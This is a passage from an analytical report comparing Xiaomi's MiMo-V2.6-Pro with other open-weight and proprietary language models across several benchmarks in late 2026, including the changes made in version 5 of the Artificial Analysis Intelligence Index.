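The unexplained jump on DeepSWE, from 19.0 to 58.4, came during the stages that rely most on imitation. Data from Claude, Xiaomi's own data, or both could have contributed, and the public evidence doesn't show which. Distillation is less likely to have helped with AA-Omniscience, because coding sessions contain few of the obscure facts it tests.

Any distillation could also have influenced the AI judges. A model that has learned from Claude may write like Claude, and Claude Opus 5, which decides about a third of the comparisons on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, might prefer that style. If it picked MiMo in 55% of the cases that should be even, MiMo's overall win rate would rise from 50% to 51.7%, adding 12 Elo points, or 0.15 points on the index. MiMo's lead was several times as large, even over GLM-5.3, which Xiaomi listed at 45 instead of 44 in its launch comparison, according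 to TechNode. Any such bias might also favour GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 if their makers trained them on Claude's outputs.

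## September to December 2026: results on other tests

Tests outside the Intelligence Index support MiMo-V2.6-Pro's lead among open-weight models for some kinds of work but not others. The model came first at repairing software and finding security holes, and until mid-October it was also first with people who used AI agents for their own tasks. It came third at finding errors in scientific papers. On questions about video with sound, it did worse than an older and much smaller Xiaomi model.

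Xiaomi publicised four of the better results on 15 October, three from Artificial Analysis and one from Arena, the company formerly called LMArena. The Chinese news site 华商网 reported them in *小米MiMo-V2.6-Pro上线仅三周* (2026). MiMo ranked first among open-weight models on FrontierCode 1.1, the Cyber Index and Agent Arena, and second on AA-3D. Companies tend to announce the tests on which they did well, so these four results are little help in identifying the model's weaknesses.

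### Code that a maintainer would accept

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It measures whether the people who maintain a project would merge a patch, meaning add it to their code, while most coding tests accept any patch that passes a set of test programs. The instructions are also less detailed than usual, and Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that the model has to infer what the maintainer wants. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch earns points for each criterion it meets but scores zero if it fails any "blocker" criterion. The main result is the average of five attempts at each of the 100 hardest tasks.

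MiMo scored 45%, at an average cost of $0.18 per task. Its closest open-weight rivals in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which also lists scores on version 1.1, were Kimi K3 with 44.2% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 43.9%. MiMo's lead of 0.8 percentage points over Kimi K3 is less than one task in a hundred, and with 100 tasks the standard error of each score could be up to 5 points.

The scores may also come from different testers. Cognition's comparison leaves out MiMo, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists FrontierCode 1.1 among its former tests, so MiMo's 45% probably comes from a run by Artificial Analysis. On the newer FrontierCode 2.0, the two companies' scores for the same leading models differ by up to about a point. The three open-weight models were effectively tied, behind Grok 4.7 (47.6%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (54.6%).

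Kimi K3's result is surprising because the model had done far worse than MiMo on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Cognition points out that Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks state exactly what the model must achieve. In one task, the model must replace part of a Python library with code that runs at least 5,000 times faster. FrontierCode puts more weight on unstated expectations, such as reusing existing code and following the project's conventions, so a model can be good at one test and mediocre at the other.

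Xiaomi's grader rewarded tidy patches during training, which is very close to what FrontierCode rewards. That may have helped MiMo keep up on FrontierCode with models that had matched or beaten it on other coding tests. The skill is also useful outside the test, because tidy code is easier to maintain.

### Finding and fixing security holes

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Cyber Index on 25 September, four days after MiMo's release. It measures defensive work: a model gets a program's source code and has to find vulnerabilities, show that they are real, or repair them without breaking anything else. No task asks for a working attack. The index combines three tests:

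| Test | Contributor | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | Collinear AI | Find a vulnerability in a described area of a program and patch it; 120 tasks |
| DeepsecBench-AA | Vercel | Find vulnerabilities that experts have already confirmed |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Berkeley RDI | Find, reproduce and patch memory errors in C and C++ programs; 131 tasks |

MiMo scored 56. Xiaomi's announcement, as 华商网 reported it, gave no scores for rivals, so the size of the lead is unclear. The result is more credible because the first two tests are private. The third test is more like Xiaomi's training, in which MiMo had to trigger known bugs. 凤凰网 reports that those bugs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs until they crash. Practice on these crashes would help with memory errors in C and C++ even if none of the test's bugs were in the training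 data.

GLM-5.3 was already known in security for its results on ExploitBench, which gives points for successful attacks. It could be better than MiMo at attacking and still rank below it on the Cyber Index, because an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender also has to repair the program and keep it working.

### Real users' tasks

Agent Arena has no fixed set of tasks. People use agents for their own work, and Arena evaluates the models in those sessions by whether the task was completed and how the user responded. This makes it harder to train for than a public test. But nobody can rerun the same tasks later, and a user may be pleased with work that contains a mistake they didn't notice.

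Xiaomi announced that it ranked first among open-weight models, at a cost of about $0.11 per task. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* gives later results for the models on Arena's cost frontier, with the median cost over the previous two weeks. The table leaves out two cheaper settings of GPT-6 Luna, which both had negative scores.

| Model | Weights | Net improvement | Cost per task |
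|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Proprietary | +20.35% | $6.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Proprietary | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | Proprietary | +13.72% | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | Open | +5.13% | $0.19 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | +3.74% | $0.12 |
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | Proprietary | +2.86% | $0.08 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Open | +2.54% | $0.06 |

DeepSeek's model had overtaken MiMo by then. The DeepSeek model's name includes the date 17 October, two days after Xiaomi's announcement, so MiMo may have lost the lead very soon after Xiaomi publicised it. MiMo was still on the cost frontier because DeepSeek's model cost about 60% more per task.

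The gap between MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the proprietary models is much larger than the gap between the open models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored ten points higher than Pro and cost 63 cents more per task. The extra cost is probably worth paying for work that an employee would otherwise have to redo. Xiaomi's Flash scored only 1.2 points lower than Pro at half the cost, which makes Pro harder to justify for simple tasks.

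### Web pages, 3D scenes and video

Design Arena ranks models by people's votes on what they build. 凤凰网 reported MiMo's places in three categories at launch:

| Category | Among open-weight models | Among all models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, overall | 3rd | 8th |
| Chat, websites | 2nd | 4th |
| Agents, web apps | 2nd | 6th |

Only three models ranked above MiMo in Design Arena's website category, and one of them was open-weight. MiMo beat Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on websites, and beat those three and Kimi K3 on web apps. Those three proprietary models all scored higher than MiMo on the Intelligence Index, but Design Arena voters judge a page largely by how it looks and works, and the index has no component for that. MiMo had also been trained on visual design during reinforcement learning.

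On AA-3D, which tests interactive 3D scenes, MiMo came second among open-weight models. Xiaomi's announcement, as reported, named neither the winner nor the scores.

An academic benchmark, *Code2Video-Compass* (2026), tests a related skill, writing programs that generate a video from a text description, an image or another video. It ranks 18 models on each of 15 measures and averages the ranks. MiMo's average rank of 8.73 was the best among open-weight models, just ahead of the 9.07 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Moonshot model. Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 1.07.

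MiMo and Kimi K3.1 Pro are only five places apart across all the measures, since their averages multiplied by 15 give totals of 131 and 136. When the researchers merged measures that largely duplicated each other, some models moved by one position, which could reverse the order of two neighbours.

Among open-weight models, MiMo led nine of the ten objective measures of quality, accuracy to the prompt and fidelity to the source, while Kimi K3.1 Pro led the tenth and all five subjective measures. MiMo's programs ran successfully 87% of the time, against 82% for Kimi K3.1 Pro's. MiMo is the better choice for copying a given clip faithfully, while Kimi K3.1 Pro seems better for making an attractive video.

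How Xiaomi graded MiMo's work in training may partly explain its profile. According to 凤凰网, when the task was to copy a design, the reward came mainly from measures such as pixel-by-pixel similarity. For open-ended designs, graders checked that the result ran and followed the instructions, then compared the attempts with each other. Training on copying should improve fidelity more than taste. But this doesn't explain MiMo's success with voters on Design Arena, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may simply be better at design than Kimi K3 was.

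### Errors in scientific papers

The clearest evidence against a general lead comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper that introduces another family of open models. *K2-Horizon* tested how many of the known problems in scientific papers each model could find. The researchers ran the open-weight models on their own servers. For MiMo, they used MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL, the version anyone can download from Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face.

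| Model | Issues found | Serious issues found, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 45 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 42 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8% | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 36.8% | 30 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 35.7% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.5% | 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 27 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the two models that MiMo had overtaken on the Intelligence Index, were far ahead of it on this test. GPT-6 Astra found 555 issues, which implies a total of about 717. GLM-5.3 therefore found roughly 105 more than MiMo, far too many for rounding or a few lucky answers to explain. Each model read each paper only once, so repeating the test would change the numbers somewhat. The researchers had an interest in their own model's result, but no obvious reason to favour GLM-5.3 over MiMo.

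To do well on this test, a model has to think of everything that could be wrong with a paper. It gets one answer per paper, with no test program to check whether it has missed something. MiMo had mostly practised coding, where it could run the program and try again, and Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6*, describes a grader that steered the model toward shorter solutions. MiMo may therefore have learned to stop early, which is more useful for writing a patch than for reviewing a paper. This is a guess, and a gap in scientific knowledge could have had the same effect.

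Xiaomi's own example of scientific work is more flattering. Its materials team had MiMo look for a new material to capture PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, from water. 凤凰网 reports that the model reviewed papers and patents, proposed designs, checked whether they were new, and set up simulations to test them. In simulation, two of the designs absorbed PFAS between a million and ten million times as well as a reference material. The team said the work took two or three days instead of the usual month. Dou Jinhu, a materials scientist at Peking University, compared the model's research ability to that of a well-trained doctoral researcher.

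This is a single project that Xiaomi chose to publicise. No rival model did the same work, and there is no physical sample of either material. The project does show MiMo using tools over many steps, which is closer to its training than reading a paper and listing the flaws. The two results are compatible, but only the paper-reading test compares MiMo with other models.

### Video with sound

On *EvaOmni* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound and pictures together, MiMo-V2.6-Pro answered 51.8% of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 72.3%. Two other Xiaomi models, MiMo-V2.6-Flash (53.6%) and the older MiMo-V2.5 (56.8%), also did better than MiMo-V2.6-Pro, even though each has 310 billion parameters, less than a third as many. The benchmark also scores how well a model locates the evidence for its answer, and the three Xiaomi models ranked in the same order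 on that measure.

A likely reason is that Pro was trained on much less image, video and audio data. According to Xiaomi's technical report, the stage of pre-training that included such data used 22 trillion tokens for Flash, nearly half of Flash's total, and 3 trillion for Pro, a tenth of Pro's total. Pro's greater size evidently didn't make up for the difference.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Flash also scored 3.2 points lower than MiMo-V2.5. The reinforcement learning had no category for understanding video or sound, so the new models may have lost a little of that ability while they learned to work as agents. For a product that has to understand what people say and do on video, Xiaomi's older model looks like the better starting point.

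### The claim of parity with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

At launch, 凤凰网 wrote that MiMo could match Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on most agent benchmarks. The French report *Xiaomi lance les modèles d'agents IA omnimodaux MiMo-V2.6* said it beat Opus 5 on key tests. In Xiaomi's launch figures, MiMo did score slightly higher than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the public edition of AutomationBench.

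Outside tests support this most strongly in web design, where Design Arena voters preferred MiMo to both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 on websites and web apps. On the Intelligence Index, MiMo was within about a point of GPT-5.6 Sol but roughly five points behind Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, even Xiaomi's own figure for MiMo is about 14 percentage points below Artificial Analysis's result for Opus 5. It is therefore fair to say that MiMo nearly matches GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score, but not that it matches Opus 5 on most agentic work.

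The results from October are less helpful on this point because Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models by then. Claude Opus 5.5 led MiMo by almost ten percentage points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by nearly seventeen on Agent Arena. Some of that gap may come from progress since Opus 5, but a customer choosing a model in late October would have compared MiMo with Opus 5.5.

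## October to December 2026: version 5 of the index and the new ranking

MiMo-V2.6-Pro apparently kept first place among models with downloadable weights as long as Artificial Analysis used version 4.3.2 of the index. The closest model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, an October update of a model that had scored 39. The update scored 45 and ranked second of 121 large open-weight models on 19 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. It cost twice as much as MiMo, at $0.26 per task, but was more than four times as fast, at 230 tokens per second.

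Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat 46, scoring 55 on version 4.3.2 on 23 October, but Moonshot didn't publish the weights until 4 November, eight days after Artificial Analysis replaced that version. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* therefore listed it as a proprietary model. MiMo lost the open-weights lead on version 4.3.2 only if a model counts as open-weights when its developer has promised to release the weights but hasn't yet done so.

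### How Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 55

Kimi K3.1 Pro is no larger than Kimi K3, which scored 44. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. To save computation on long texts, Moonshot also made some layers compare each token with only part of the text, as Xiaomi had done in MiMo-V2-Flash.

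About half of the 11-point gain came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the score rose from 13% to 67%, adding 5.4 index points. The GDPval-AA score rose from 1534 to 1846 Elo, adding 1.6 points, and the AutomationBench-AA score rose from 58% to 73%, adding about 0.8. Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and SciCode together added only 0.9. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the results for both models.

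Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task, 16 times as much as MiMo, so MiMo stayed on the cost frontier. But MiMo had lost its lead on the Cyber Index, where its score of 56 was now below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017's 57.

### What changed in version 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October and called it the biggest upgrade since January. Two new tests make up 30% of the index by weight, and the share of held-out tests rose from 45% to 60%.

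| Component | Weight in 4.3.2 | Weight in 5 | Held out in 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% | No |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | – | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10% | No |
| SciCode | 10% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | 15% | No |
| CritPt (version 2 in index 5) | 10% | 10% | Yes |
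| AA-Omniscience (version 1.1 in index 5) | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Diamond in index 5) | 10% | 10% | No |
| AA-LCR | 5% | – | – |

FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks in real open-source projects. Like FrontierCode 1.1, it tests whether a maintainer would accept the model's patch. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks that an agent carries out from a command line. A task counts as solved only if all its test programs pass.

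HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. It includes questions with images, which Artificial Analysis had left out of the older exam. AA-Omniscience now has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, and corrected others. The median model lost only 0.6 points as a result, on a scale from –100 to 100.

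The change to CritPt had a larger effect. The CritPt team revised the test's problems, and Artificial Analysis now uses only 40 of the 70, having removed the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. Scores nearly doubled, even though removing those problems should have lowered them. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 32% to 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 25% to 45%. Scores probably rose mainly because models can now run Python code while they work. The revisions may also have helped, since Artificial Analysis had marked the old version as under review in September.

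Without GDPval-AA, at most 15% of the index depends on AI judges choosing between two submissions, down from 25%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the same nine tests and weights for version 5.0.1, a later patch.

### Two scores of 46 that don't match

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5, the same number that MiMo had scored on version 4.3.2. But on version 4.3.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro was nine points ahead of MiMo.

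The table compares scores on version 5 with those on the previous version. The older scores come mostly from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) and from Artificial Analysis. A dash means no score was found.

| Model | Weights on 27 October | Version 4.3 or 4.3.2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Proprietary | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Proprietary | 53 | 57 |
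| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | Proprietary | – | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Proprietary | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Promised | 55 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | Proprietary | – | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | Open | 45 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | Open | 44 | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 46 | – |

The September revisions had lowered all models' scores, including those of the leaders. Under version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 kept its score and GPT-6 Astra gained four points, while the three open-weight models scored under both versions lost between nine and thirteen points. All open-weight models now ranked below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper and weaker models.

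Not all proprietary models did well, though. Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost three points and scored 25.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, almost the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. No model led on all nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led on three, GPT-6 Astra on two, and four others on one each, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Where MiMo-V2.6-Pro would stand

No version 5 total or set of component scores for MiMo-V2.6-Pro has been found. Artificial Analysis evidently ran the model at some point, because it has published the model's time per task on version 5.0.2. But it had scored few models by the launch. Raschka (2026) keeps a gallery of language models, 87 of which have pages on Artificial Analysis's website. On 2 November, only 15 of the 87 had a version 5 total. Globaia, whose website had used the index to chart progress since 2023, switched to another measure in November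 because version 5 covered only the newest models.

GLM-5.3 may therefore have ranked first among models with released weights only because MiMo had no score yet. If Artificial Analysis had already tested MiMo, then MiMo scored at most 32, since Artificial Analysis gave that as the highest score among these models. MiMo would then have lost about 14 points or more, which is quite possible given that GLM-5.3 lost 12 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 lost 13.

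MiMo had led GLM-5.3 by only about two points, and the new weights probably favour GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis halved the weight of GDP.pdf, the most likely source of MiMo's lead. Terminal-Bench 4.0, where GLM-5.3 solved 42% of the jobs and MiMo 34.9% by Xiaomi's own count, kept its full weight. The science tests gained weight, and GLM-5.3 had found far more errors in scientific papers than MiMo. But MiMo accepts images, which could help it on HLE-Diamond, and it had done well on FrontierCode 1.1.

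Small differences in score are also less informative on version 5. The standard error from the choice of tasks could be as high as about 1.5 index points, compared with 1.0 for version 4.3.2 by the same method. Part of the increase is due to coverage, because the new figure covers 80% of the index and the old one 60%. CritPt now has 40 problems, and 15% of the index depends on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science. A score of 31 or 33 for MiMo would hardly have settled whether it was better than GLM-5.3.

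### Why the gap grew from 3 points to 12

Artificial Analysis reported that open-weight models had fallen further behind, from 3 points to 12. Both figures compare Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on version 4.3.2 and 46 on version 5, with Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on both. But Kimi's weights weren't out yet. For models that people could download, the gap grew from 12 points, with MiMo as the best, to 26, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3 as the best.

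Part of the growth is a change of scale, because version 5 spreads scores further apart in general. The gap between the lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model's settings share the same weights and training, so these increases have nothing to do with the difference between open and proprietary models. At these rates, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 would have grown from 3 points to between 4 and 6.

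杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, attributes the rest to version 5 removing the points that models had gained by optimising for public question banks. If so, the gap should be largest on the held-out tests. The table shows how much each test with known results for both models contributes to the 12-point gap. A minus sign means that Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead.

| Test | Held out? | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap in index points |
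|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Yes | 70% | 73% | –0.2 |
| GDP.pdf | No | 26% | 31% | –0.3 |

The two largest percentage gaps are on tests with public questions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead on one of the held-out tests. CritPt's answers were already secret in version 4.3.2, so secrecy can't explain why the gap on it grew from 7 percentage points to 16. Only FrontierCode 2.0 fits 杨's account well.

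The pattern looks more like a weakness in science, since Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond and CritPt account for 8.5 of the 12 points. Franzen reports that Moonshot's own tests on Terminal-Bench-Science also showed Kimi K3.1 Pro well behind, with 38.1 against 63.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research, which suggests that the company had concentrated on those areas.

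Other open-weight models were weaker still. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 solved 13% of Terminal-Bench-Science, and most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10%. But DeepSeek's model scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, more than Gemini 4 Argon.

Two results are still consistent with the idea that Moonshot trained for particular tests. First, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has the same format, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about the same on both. Second, Terminal-Bench 4.0 joined the index on 7 September, and by late October Moonshot had raised its score on that test fivefold.

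But the skill extends beyond the test. Arena also measures how reliably agents run commands in its users' sessions, and 问舟 reports that Kimi K3 was 4.5% below average on this measure, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 7.9% above it. Moonshot could not have memorised those tasks. The model seems to have become much better at command-line work without improving as much in the scientific knowledge that Terminal-Bench-Science also requires.

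The other odd result is on HLE-Diamond. On the old Humanity's Last Exam, Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 52% and Claude Opus 5.5 61%. On the refined version, Kimi dropped 15 points and Opus gained 7. The refinement may have corrected wrong answers in the old key, which would lower the score of a model that had learned that key in training and raise the score of one whose correct answers had been marked wrong. However, the greater share of knowledge questions or the return of images could have had the same effect, and a breakdown of Kimi's score by question type would be needed to identify the cause.

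Most of the widening seems to come from tests of skills that the open-weight models lack, and some from the stretched scale. Memorised public questions probably played a smaller part. Missing skills and memorisation overlap as explanations, however, because a lab that trains hard for the kinds of task in one version may be weak at the kinds added in the next.

### The Progress Index

On the day it released version 5, Artificial Analysis also introduced the Progress Index, which puts its results for old and new models on one scale. 杨 reports that the index covers the main language models released since November 2022 and borrows its method from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out that method, which estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty at the same time.

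It is a form of item response theory, which school examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, a model with capability *C* gets the following share of a test with difficulty *D*:

share = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* says how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *C* equals *D*, the model gets 50%. With *a* = 0.1 (a made-up value), a model 20 points above the difficulty gets 88%, and one 20 points below gets 12%.

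Results from models that took both old and new tests put the tests on one scale. Suppose GLM-5.3's capability is known from the tests in version 4.3.2, and it then gets 12% on a new test. The formula puts that test's difficulty 20 points above GLM-5.3's capability. Other models' scores on the new test can then be converted to the same scale. A harder test raises the estimate of *D* without changing the models' estimated capabilities, whereas on the Intelligence Index it lowers their scores.

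The Progress Index would be the natural place to compare MiMo-V2.6-Pro with later models, but no value for MiMo has been found there either. Like the Intelligence Index, it reduces capability to a single number, which hides an uneven profile such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's and depends on which tests are included.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) had warned in August against measuring all models with one fixed set of tests, because every test reflects the period when it was written. Linking tests statistically reduces that problem, but it assumes that tests from 2023 and 2026 measure the same underlying ability, which may not be true of simple questions and weeks of simulated office work.

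*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also measures the gap in time, calculating how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) relates these lags to the Progress Index and says that Ergo had reached the level of Claude Fable 5.

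The 12-point gap and the three-month lag measure different things, because the lag depends on how fast the proprietary models were improving. When they improve quickly, a model can be far behind in points but only a little behind in time.

### The standings in early December

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were now available, led the open-weight models in early December. EconoTimes put its score on the Intelligence Index at 46 to 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the best proprietary models, and reported that it had ranked fourth overall at times. That ranking must refer to version 4.3.2, because when version 5 launched, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came sixth.

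Behind it, the highest reported version 5 score among models with released weights was still 32, shared by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3. Amazon's Ergo may well have been ahead of both, since it matched Claude Fable 5, which had been six points ahead of GLM-5.3 on version 4.3. No Intelligence Index score for Ergo has been found.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which replaced MiMo as the top open-weight model on the index, also ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, which measures how well models do with real users. It ranked 13th overall there, with a net improvement of 5.1%, up from 0.9% for Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had achieved almost the same result at a much lower price.

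Kimi K3.1 Pro is expensive for an open-weights model. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored nine points higher on version 5. Companies that want to run Kimi themselves need at least 1.4 terabytes just to store a compressed copy.

EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on access to advanced computing might delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which had been due that month, until 2027. The same limits could stretch the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more.
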